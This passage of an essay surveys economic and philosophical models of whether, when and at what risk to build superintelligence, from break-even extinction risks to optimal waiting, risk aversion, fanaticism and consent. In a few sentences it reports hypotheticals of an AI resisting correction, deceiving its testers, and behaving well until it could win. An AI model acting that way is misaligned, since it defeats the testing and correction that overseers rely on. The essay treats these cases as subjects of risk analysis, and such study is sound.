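Jones's break-even risks compare launching now with never launching, so they have the same limitation as Bostrom's 97%. Suppose AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, and waiting ten years would cut the one-time risk to 5%. With a coefficient of 2, waiting gives a total welfare of about 413, compared with 325 for never launching. The break-even risk for launching now falls from 29% to about 10% when the alternative is waiting. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and says that calculations like his apply at that point. He also cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delay can be best when some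 of the harm from a new technology is irreversible.

The models may also understate the risk of halting technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that much of this literature treats a halt as perfectly safe, although dangerous technologies may already exist.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same formula for the break-even risk but reach a much more cautious answer. They think an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people would bring explosive growth only if it also took over the main decisions, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back.

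The preferred case assumes a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and annual growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it. Under these assumptions, a planner maximizing human welfare should launch the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2.

They also consider an AI that starts out aligned but later causes disaster because it resists correction when circumstances change. In the preferred case, the planner would accept certain extinction in return for faster growth only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never launch the AI.

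The break-even risk of 0.28% results more from how Growiec and Prettner value life than from their coefficient. They set the value of life at zero when consumption is at a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. Using Jones's value, with everything else unchanged, raises the break-even risk to about 16%. That is still lower than many estimates of the danger, but meeting it would not require near-certain safety.

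Growiec and Prettner's figures for logarithmic utility are less sensitive to this choice, since a year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption. They find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year and is eight times as high after seven years, so people who made this sacrifice would reach each level of consumption seven years later than they otherwise would.

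### How much to spend on safety

If people are going to build superintelligence anyway, they can spend money to make it less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

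Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also runs the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Across these runs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. None of these results count future generations.

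These figures seem to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 version. In his main case, Jones values removing *all* the removable risk at 0.6 of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model apparently measures spending relative to ten years' income but the value of life relative to one year's, which overstates the benefit of safety spending relative to its cost by a factor of ten.

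With that corrected, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. By a rough estimate, only about 15% of the runs would justify any spending. But the main case assumes a risk of only 1%. If Jones's other assumptions stay the same, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year for ten years. So Jones's conclusion that large spending is justified still holds at the typical researcher's estimate of the risk, but not at 1%.

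The answer also depends on how much safety spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. If a year's GDP spent on safety would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half, safety spending would be worthwhile at any risk above about 1%.

### Adding up deaths

Jones's model, like Bostrom's first, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the break-even risk.

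If extinction is as far below zero in value as the future without AI is above it, B is −325 instead of 0. With a coefficient of 2, the break-even risk for 10% growth then falls from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 17% if the death rate also halves. These reductions of roughly half are smaller than the reduction from taking longer lives out of the model.

Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for treating individual death and human extinction differently. A person who dies may leave children behind, but nobody is left after an extinction, so people's willingness to risk their own lives may be a poor guide to what humanity should risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest accounting for this with a higher discount rate, but that does not work for immediate extinction. In their preferred case, raising the rate from 1% to 3% *increases* the acceptable risk from 0.22% to 0.28%.

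### One planner for everyone

All these models have a single planner choosing for identical people, but real people's interests differ a great deal. In Jones's simpler model with a coefficient of 2, an American with average consumption would switch on an AI that brought 10% growth only if the yearly risk were below 1.7%. Someone who consumed half as much would accept up to 4%, and someone who consumed twice as much would accept only 0.8%. Since most people are poorer than the average American, a worldwide vote might favour a bigger gamble than Jones's figures suggest.

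But this assumes that the poor would get their share of the gains. If everyone got 10% growth and still faced the same risk of extinction, but only one person in ten got the longer life, the break-even risk in the richer model would fall from 29% to 8%.

Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to build superintelligence, and the careers of such people suggest they tolerate more risk than most. In their model, replacing a planner whose coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5 with one who has logarithmic utility raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.28% to 45%. Jones points out in his 2025 paper that AI companies also impose most of the danger on outsiders, so they have too little reason to reduce it. He asks whether governments should tax the chips that run AI and spend the money on safety research.

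## Counting future generations

A launch that is a good bet for people alive today may be a bad one for everyone who could live after them. On an impersonal view, those later people count as much as people alive today, so securing a long future for humanity matters most. This view usually favours waiting much longer than the interests of living people do.

### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. If people instead ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

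Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so by this reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

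Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts the same however many other people exist, and that it counts the same whenever that person lives. He thought that relaxing the last two assumptions somewhat would not change the conclusion. But he added that someone who counts only existing people should put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 models are limited to existing people.

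### How long humanity should wait

Humanity might also die out while it waits. Bostrom describes a simple model from 2021, by Damon Binder, that compares this background risk with the risk of launching. Let h be the yearly background risk, and p(t) the probability of catastrophe if people launch after t years. To have a long future, humanity must survive both the wait and the launch. The probability of this is

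e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule for when to stop waiting:

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h

The left-hand side is the yearly percentage increase in the chance that a launch would succeed. People should wait as long as this is greater than the background risk, and launch when the two are equal. If p falls at a continuous rate r, they are equal when p reaches h / (h + r).

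If the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is in about 38 years, when the risk of launching will have fallen to just under 1%. The table compares this with launching now and with the best time for people alive today, using the life expectancies from Bostrom's 2026 models.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Humanity's chance of a long future | Expected years for a living person |
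|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 910 |
| In 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 565 |

If a long future is worth 100 and extinction 0, waiting 38 years is worth about 95. Launching now would be better only if its risk of extinction were below about 5%. This comparison doesn't rely on tiny probabilities of vast value, since waiting raises humanity's chance of a long future from 50% to 95%.

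People alive today would do better on average with an immediate launch at 50% risk than with the 38-year wait, during which about 61% of them would die. The two views lead to such different waits mainly because a person's yearly risk of death, 2.5% in Bostrom's models, is 25 times the background risk we assumed for humanity.

### Other dangers during the wait

The best wait depends heavily on the background risk. The next table keeps the same starting risk of 50%, falling by 10% a year.

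| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 103 years | 0.001% |
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 1% | 17 years | 9% |
| 5% | 4 years | 32% |

The first row is roughly the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century. If nature were the only other danger, humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting. But other technologies are probably much more dangerous, and a superintelligence might protect people from them. Bostrom expects this part of the background risk to rise. If it jumped from 0.1% to 1% a year within the next decade, the best wait in the example would fall from 38 years to 17.

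Nobody knows how large these other risks are. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity. The experts' median forecast was a 10.25% chance that by 2100 a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters' median was 4%. Clancy estimates that the experts put the yearly risk of *extinction* 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. If their forecasts covered all the background risk, and the risk of launching fell by 10% a year, the experts should want to launch about 47 years sooner than the superforecasters.

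Clancy was considering whether to speed up science in general. The experts' higher forecasts count against doing so, because faster science would bring the dangerous biology sooner. Clancy also thinks AI could make bioweapons easier to develop. Building more capable systems on the way to superintelligence may therefore increase the background risk that a superintelligence is supposed to remove.

### Whether faster growth makes humanity safer

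Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general argument for speed. Suppose civilization has to pass through a stage of technology with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.5% before it reaches one with almost no risk. If the dangerous stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If faster progress shortens it to 50 years, the chance is 22%. Stopping partway would be worst, because people would face the danger forever. If no safe stage exists, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed.

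They think a safe stage is plausible because people become willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, as in Jones's models. In their own model, this gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1. In their main example, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then falls towards zero, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely.

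Jumping ten years ahead in that example raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, which justifies a one-time risk of at most about 1.1%. Superintelligence would justify a much larger risk if it removed all the other dangers at once. With a 65% chance of surviving without it, launching would then be better than never launching as long as the risk from launching was below 35%.

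Much of the danger from superintelligence comes from introducing it, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat separately from the danger of living with technology that already exists. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, introducing it sooner does not change the total risk. But if doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the yearly risk, and policy does not respond, faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Risk could easily rise this steeply with superintelligence if faster development leaves less time for safety research.

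Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is about technology as a whole. In their December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still want to halt work on superintelligence, as long as vaccines, other medical research and ordinary economic growth continued.

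Even for other technologies, wealth may not bring safety. One reader of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear a rival will conquer them. Growiec and Prettner add that the risk might never start to fall if countries fail to coordinate, or if people lock in an AI's values before they realize that growth is making the world more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

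### The cost of never building

Many people who want to delay superintelligence would consider it a disaster if nobody ever built it. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Bostrom said that getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state could count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview, he thinks never building highly capable AI would be tragic, and many people who worry about existential risk agree.

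Nate Soares agrees, partly because he expects aliens to overrun humans who lack superintelligence, and partly because he thinks people need its help to work out what the best future would be. His odds imply that people would achieve less than 3% of the potential value without superintelligence. Someone who doubts that the aliens will come, and thinks a universe full of flourishing human civilizations is nearly as good as possible, might expect them to achieve around 80%.

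In Binder's model, never building superintelligence has zero value. With a constant background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000. So even a very dangerous launch is better than none. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that nothing else would ever lower the background risk and that a successful launch would end it.

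A temporary halt could become permanent. Bostrom imagines a case in which the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to gain by waiting a few more decades, and by the time those decades have passed, others in the same position have replaced them. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. An effective worldwide ban of the kind MIRI wants could create such a body, and would leave nowhere else for development to continue.

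If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, a yearly chance of one has the same effect as background risk. A 1% chance each year would reduce the best wait in the main example from 38 years to 16, and raise the risk at launch from 0.9% to 9.5%. Discounting the future by 1% a year would also do this. (Jones found that giving the future *more* weight could justify a bigger gamble if AI lengthened lives, but he was comparing a launch with never launching.)

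The risk that a halt becomes permanent might instead come entirely at the start, when governments set it up. If launching now carries a 50% risk, halting and then launching in 38 years is better as long as the chance of a permanent halt is below about 48%. If the risk today is only 10%, the best wait is 22 years, and a 7% chance of a permanent halt is enough to make launching now better. People who think alignment will probably go well therefore have much more reason to worry about a permanent halt.

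### Whether the future will be long

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years assumes that humanity could last for about a billion years if it survives the present dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this kind of assumption. In a *Summary* of one of Thorstad's papers, Riley Harris explains that Thorstad considers reducing existential risk important, but not overwhelmingly so if the risks are severe. The case for reducing risk is stronger when the risk is lower.

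If a constant yearly risk of extinction remains after a successful launch, the future lasts an average of 1 divided by that risk, in years. Making the launch one percentage point safer adds 1% of that length to the expected future.

| Yearly risk after a successful launch | Average length of the future | Gain from a launch one percentage point safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years |
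| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| One in a billion | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

The astronomical figure therefore requires the risk to fall to almost nothing and stay there. A superintelligence might achieve this by preventing wars and new weapons. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner report Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted that the present danger is temporary without defending the claim well.

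In Binder's model, the best wait is still 38 years if the future is short, because a short future reduces the benefit of a safer launch and the loss from delay in the same proportion. A short future therefore doesn't by itself favour an earlier launch, but it does change how heavily this view should weigh against the interests of people alive today. If a slightly safer launch adds 10 million years to civilization, almost nothing we could do for living people compares with it. If it adds 10 years, the deaths of most of today's population during the wait are a serious reason to launch sooner.

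### Whether waiting lowers the risk

All these waits depend on safety research making the launch less dangerous. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence launched then would carry a 50% risk, and that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. At that pace, alignment would take about 50 years to solve. Under Binder's rule, people should wait all 50 years as long as the background risk is below 1% a year. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain.

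Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. His model starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk and strict safety rules would cut this to about 40%. Gan treats the rules as a 12-month pause at the start, which lowers the risk to 40% only if each month of research removes 8.3% of all later risk. If research were half as productive, the pause would reduce the risk only to about 57% in his model. If research achieved nothing, the risk would rise slightly, to about 76%, because the models already in use could cause a catastrophe during the pause.

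Even this much doubt doesn't usually favour launching at once. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and ten years of research will either cut it to 17% or leave it unchanged. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds only about a 1% risk, so it is worthwhile if the research has at least a 2% chance of working. With a background risk of 2% a year, that chance has to be above 34%.

A halt could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI would advance explosively once it ended, leaving people no time to learn from weaker systems. If ten years of research cut the risk from 50% to 17%, but this sudden progress then doubled it to 35%, waiting would still have helped. Waiting would make things worse only if the sudden progress nearly tripled the risk.

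The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's scenario, the first models are fairly safe to keep in use, so an early pause adds little danger. By the end of full-speed development, keeping the strongest model in use for another month would carry a risk of about 45%. Bostrom's proposal to pause after the system exists therefore makes sense only if developers can keep the system where it can do little harm.

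How developers use a delay may matter more than how long it lasts. Gan considers a company that puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then develops AI at the original pace and uses the extra computing power gained in the meantime for more safety research. Even if the research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But the company would have no computing power left to serve its customers for two and a half years.

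## Whether expected value is the right test

Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% greatly raises the expected value of building superintelligence, but many people would still refuse an 8% chance of losing everything. The usual argument for choosing by expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but they can't average out after an extinction.

A series of bets that each raise expected value can make ruin almost certain. Suppose a civilization can repeatedly take a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling the value of its future and a 40% chance of destroying it. Each gamble multiplies the expected value by 1.2, so ten in a row multiply it by about 6.2, but the civilization has only a 0.6% chance of surviving all ten.

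Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considers what would happen if companies repeatedly took the 2% risk of catastrophe that Aaronson was willing to accept. If they took it with every new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the 35th release. The argument is weaker against a single launch that would end the danger if it went well, because that gamble need not be repeated. Other objections to expected value would still apply to such a launch.

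### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Her risk-weighted theory starts from the worst outcome and treats anything better as a possible improvement. Expected value multiplies the improvement by its probability, q. Buchak multiplies it by r(q), where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe, G the value of success and B the value of catastrophe, building is worth

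B + r(1 − p) × (G − B)

If r(q) is q, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use q² instead, so that a 50% chance of success counts as 25%.

Bostrom's simplest comparison is between a chance of 1,400 more years of life and a certain 40. If people weight the 1,400 years by the square of the chance of success, launching is better when (1 − p)² × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the risk of catastrophe. This lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 83%. The table shows the effect in other cases, with catastrophe valued at zero.

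| Success | Baseline | Break-even risk by expected value | With the chance of success squared | With it cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 40 | 97% | 83% | 69% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 68% | 54% |
| 100 | 60 | 40% | 23% | 16% |
| 100 | 97 | 3% | 1.5% | 1% |

This kind of caution is different from diminishing marginal utility. Someone could value every year equally and still follow Buchak's rule, or be cautious in both ways. With the exponent of 0.74 that Bostrom uses for diminishing returns, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the break-even risk is 93%. Squaring the chance of success as well lowers the break-even risk to 73%.

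The figures in the table treat the baseline as certain, which it isn't. Suppose its value of 60 is really a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of extinction from some other cause. Building and not building then each offer a chance of the same future, and the larger chance is better for anyone whose r rises with probability. The break-even risk goes back up to 40%, however cautious people are. The same reasoning applies to a choice between launching now and launching later, if both could lead to either the same future or extinction.

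Risk aversion counts heavily against building superintelligence if the alternative is a safe and modest future, but hardly at all if the alternative is about as dangerous. If superintelligence would mostly protect people from other disasters, a very risk-averse person might favor it more than someone who considers only expected value.

There is also no agreed way to choose r for a decision that affects everyone. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) explains that, for Buchak, a person's attitude to risk reflects their own judgement about how to pursue their goals. A launch would impose one attitude on billions of people who have different ones, and people who don't exist yet have no attitude to consult.

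### When nobody knows the probabilities

Buchak's rule still requires a value for p, and the evidence is compatible with a very wide range of values. The maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, doesn't require any probabilities.

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) uses maximin to answer critics who say policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Tokson points out that governments already regulate dangers such as pandemics and climate change without exact probabilities. He adds that a majority of AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That claim may be too strong, since the median answer in the 2023 survey was 10% for only one of the question's four wordings.

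Tokson draws a fairly modest conclusion from maximin. He was defending a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers, and he accepts that regulation might be a mistake if it blocked benefits greater than the harm it prevented.

Applied literally, maximin would forbid building superintelligence even at a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction, if the worst that could happen otherwise were ordinary life. But even without superintelligence, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone. The worst cases are then equally bad, so maximin gives no answer.

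The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to precautionary rules in general. He thinks it is reasonable to pay for protection against a small chance of complete disaster. But he writes in *Paralyzing Principle* that, because there are risks on all sides, a universal rule of precaution would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all".

The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst result of the alternatives. The first and third conditions fit superintelligence fairly well. The second depends on the person. Someone content with another 40 years of life might meet it, while someone with a fatal illness would not.

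People can also be cautious about an uncertain probability without looking only at the worst outcome. Suppose we know only that p lies between 10% and 70%. If success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, building is worth between 30 and 90. Someone who dislikes this uncertainty might give the lower figure three-quarters of the weight and value building at 45. That is worse than a baseline of 60 but better than a baseline of 10. If the baseline is 10, building is better even at its lowest value of 30, so there is no need to know p more exactly.

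The baseline may be just as uncertain, though. If it is worth between 20 and 80, its lowest estimate is below the lowest estimate of 30 for building, so a person who considered only the lowest estimates would choose to build. As with Buchak's rule, caution favours the baseline only if people have better reasons to be confident in it.

Given the uncertainty, Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they cannot do this with their present tests, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will face, and a clever enough model could deceive its testers. The tests also do not really come before deployment, because running a dangerous model for testers is already a kind of deployment.

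It is sensible to demand that a company show its plans are safe when it wants permission to risk other people's lives. This demand is less helpful to someone who thinks the world is in serious danger even without superintelligence, since nobody can show that going without it is safe either.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme conclusion in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns cases where the chance of a loss shrinks too slowly as the loss grows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. People facing such a risk should apparently pay almost anything for protection.

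The theorem does not settle whether to build superintelligence. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, losses have a limit and the expected loss is finite. The answer then depends heavily on how bad extinction is, much as Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% depended on where they put the bottom of their scale. If losses have no limit, they may have no limit without superintelligence either, and comparing one infinite expected loss with another gives no result.

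### Learning before an irreversible step

Some of this ignorance may be temporary. Suppose that building superintelligence will either gain 100 or lose 100, and that the risk of losing is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk is 50%, so building now has an expected value of 0. If people could find out the true risk first, they would build only if it were 10%, when the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 80. If it were 90%, they would not build and would stay at 0. Each case is equally likely, so finding out first raises the expected value from 0 to 40.

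Waiting is worthwhile in this example as long as the losses from delay are less than 40. The benefit is smaller if the evidence is unreliable. Learning first is worth 24 if the test is right 80% of the time, and only 8 if it is right 60% of the time.

An irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on later information, which is a loss even to someone with no aversion to risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this general point in a 1974 paper on decisions that permanently change the environment. An expected value calculation can account for this loss if it includes the option of deciding later.

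*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses the same idea to work out how quickly an economy should adopt a risky new technology. In its example, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot give it up. In the affected industries, the damage is between one and five times what the technology produces.

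Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one. By Bayes' rule, the 20% estimate falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the industries where the technology could do least harm and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises economic growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

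Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume a more powerful technology does proportionally more damage when people misuse it. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. In the published version (2024), they say this result requires the damage to be large.

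The example concerns misuse in particular industries rather than extinction, and its growth rates are far below the 10% or 30% a year in other models of advanced AI. It also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that last assumption. In Gans's model, harm shows up only when people use the technology, and wider use reveals it sooner. Suppose there are two equally important periods, and using the technology everywhere gains 100 in each period if it is harmless and loses 100 if it is harmful. Without any learning, people should adopt it if the chance of harm is below 50%. If full use in the first period reveals the truth, and people can then stop, they should adopt it at any chance of harm below 67%. They would accept a likely loss in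 the first period for the chance of a safe gain in the second. (The formula in the January 2024 draft gives a different limit, apparently because of a sign error.)

In Gans's model, caution is also best if people cannot stop using the technology where they have adopted it. Adopting it everywhere at once is best only if the chance of harm is at most one in three. If the chance is 50%, it is best to adopt it in half of the economy. If the technology is harmful, people then have an even chance of finding out, in which case they can keep it out of the other half.

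Gans was writing mainly about harms that people would survive, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, but nobody can learn from a launch that kills everyone. If experience with weaker systems shows how a superintelligence would behave, his argument supports using those systems widely and early, while Arrow and Fisher's supports holding back the superintelligence. If a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win, more experience with weaker systems would be much less useful, and so would a delay to gain it.

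### Tiny chances of enormous value

If success is good enough, expected value can favour building superintelligence at almost any risk of catastrophe. When success is worth a million times as much as the baseline and catastrophe is worth nothing, the break-even risk is 99.9999%. Someone might conclude that any chance of utopia justifies building it.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows where expected value reasoning leads. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, with the chance of working multiplied by 0.999 again, and continues on the same terms. Each exchange looks good. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working,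 and dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has to accept one of three uncomfortable conclusions:

- A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny enough chance of a big enough prize.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large improvement in the prize because its probability is slightly lower.
- A third kind of theory says that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

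Buchak's rule can still lead to recklessness by itself. Someone who squares probabilities treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion, but still prefers that chance to a safe option if the prize is more than a trillion times as good. To avoid recklessness, they also need an upper limit on how much value an outcome can have.

Such a limit also has strange results. A machine might have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second machine works in the same circumstances and saves 10,000, except that 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. The second machine seems clearly better. If engineers make a thousand changes of this kind, each multiplying the number saved on success by ten and reducing the number saved on failure by one, the last machine saves a vast number of people when it works and nobody when it fails. A timid theory may have to deny that the last machine is better than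 the first.

A limit also makes present choices depend on remote events. If enough good things have already happened in distant galaxies, the universe may be so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that people who reject recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, have to let events in ancient Egypt affect which choice is better today, and he finds fanaticism more plausible than that. The dispute continues. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines Wilkinson's argument and one by Beckstead and Thomas, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a related argument against Russell's later objections.

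Even a fanatic need not favour building superintelligence now. Suppose that launching now has a 0.1% chance of leading to utopia and waiting has a 0.2% chance. Waiting is better no matter how good utopia would be, because a better utopia raises the value of both options in the same proportion. The value of utopia can justify launching at 99.9% risk only if people will never have a better chance of reaching it.

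The same mathematics can support extreme caution. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth raises the figure to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for space settlement or digital minds, even a risk of one in 10³⁰ can mean trillions of expected deaths.

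Häggström does not think people should follow such figures literally. The risk that crossing a street will set off a global catastrophe is probably greater than that, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He takes the 8,000 deaths seriously but will not declare a one-in-a-million risk forbidden on that basis alone. In his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he recalls Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström had written in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally.

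Ignoring every risk below some fixed probability would avoid both kinds of fanaticism, but the result depends too much on how people divide up the risks. A company that ignored any risk below one in 10,000 could release 10,000 models that each came just under the limit, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price suggests a more flexible principle: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle covers only which risks deserve attention, so people who follow it may still accept a risk after examining it.

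For superintelligence, the debate matters mainly to people who think either disaster or success is almost impossible. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. At that level, he considers arguments about the distant future unnecessary, because AI might kill everyone now alive. Similarly, someone who thinks disaster is 90% likely still gives success a 10% chance, which is far too large to dismiss.

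### Who agreed to the gamble

An expected value adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a gamble can have a positive expected value even if most people would refuse it. Suppose that in a group of ten, one person expects to gain 100 and the other nine each expect to lose 10. The total is a gain of 10, but nine of the ten would vote against the gamble.

Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5, though the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people at risk.

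The story proves little about the size of the risk, because the jump also fails an expected-value test. For someone with 40 years left to live, gaining five minutes is worth a risk of death of only about one in four million. A launch might add 1,400 years to people's lives, so the same test could justify a much larger risk. The story is more persuasive about the need for permission, because most people would object to a driver who jumped the gap without asking, even if the odds were good.

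Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation, but the comparison leaves out informed consent, under which each patient can refuse. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas nobody can launch a superintelligence only for the people who want it. Häggström recognizes that giving all eight billion people a veto would amount to a ban, and that a similar rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made the world rich. Without a veto, however, people who object cannot opt out, so they have not given informed consent.

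He proposes democratic consent instead, which would require voters to understand the risks and AI to be a central issue in elections. In August 2025 he thought neither condition had been met anywhere.

The worldwide majority he later asked for might set a risk limit well below the average of people's individual limits. Suppose a third of people would accept a risk of up to 30%, a third up to 3%, and a third none at all. Their average limit is 11%, but a majority would agree to a launch only if the risk were 3% or lower. The people with the most to gain, such as the old and the sick, could be heavily outvoted.

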